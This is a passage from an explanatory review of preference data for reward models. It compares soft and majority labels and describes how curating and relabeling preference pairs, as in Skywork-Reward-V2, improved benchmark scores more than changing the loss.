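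Evidence on that question comes from classification. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and majority labels on images, politeness ratings and judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels gave equal or better accuracy on all three datasets and reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution by 32% on average. The correlation between the predictions' uncertainty and human disagreement was also 61% stronger. Reward models may benefit less, because Zhang and colleagues found that training on every vote still gave contested and clear pairs similar reward gaps.

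### Curating pairs instead of adding them

The largest recent gains came from choosing and correcting the data while keeping the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained on 26 million that passed their checks. On seven benchmarks, their 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model, including those with 70 billion parameters.

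The curation used repeated judgements only to settle on one label per pair. People verified a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. Several language models then judged further pairs, with similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers combined repeated samples from each model, then combined the models' verdicts. For the rest of the data, they kept a pair if their current reward model agreed with its label and otherwise asked the language models to judge it again. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

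In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. Curated pairs kept improving the results, and about 290,000 of them, 1.8% of the total, were enough to beat the best earlier open model. Who did the curating also mattered. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, and human filtering added 2.3. In a separate comparison of human methods, starting from a score of 71.0, the gains were:

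| What the human annotators had | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full protocol | +3.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on different but similar sets of pairs. Judgements made with better information helped far more than judgements made without it, which is a reason to spend part of a budget on careful judgements before buying more of the same kind.

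As in the HH-RLHF experiments, discarded pairs became useful once the researchers reversed their labels. Adding some of the 14 million discarded pairs, with labels reversed, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. The researchers also compared several existing 27-billion-parameter reward models built on Gemma 2. The versions with modified losses all had lower average scores than the original Skywork model, though the researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families.

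These results strongly support checking labels before refining the loss, at least when most pairs have one label of uncertain origin. They are weaker evidence for doing so when a dataset has several careful votes per pair. Much of the curation removes or reverses labels that disagree with a reward model or a panel of judges, which corrects mistakes but also discards minority preferences. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model picks a designated better response, so they can show the benefit of the corrections but can't measure the effect on predictions for pairs where informed people disagree.
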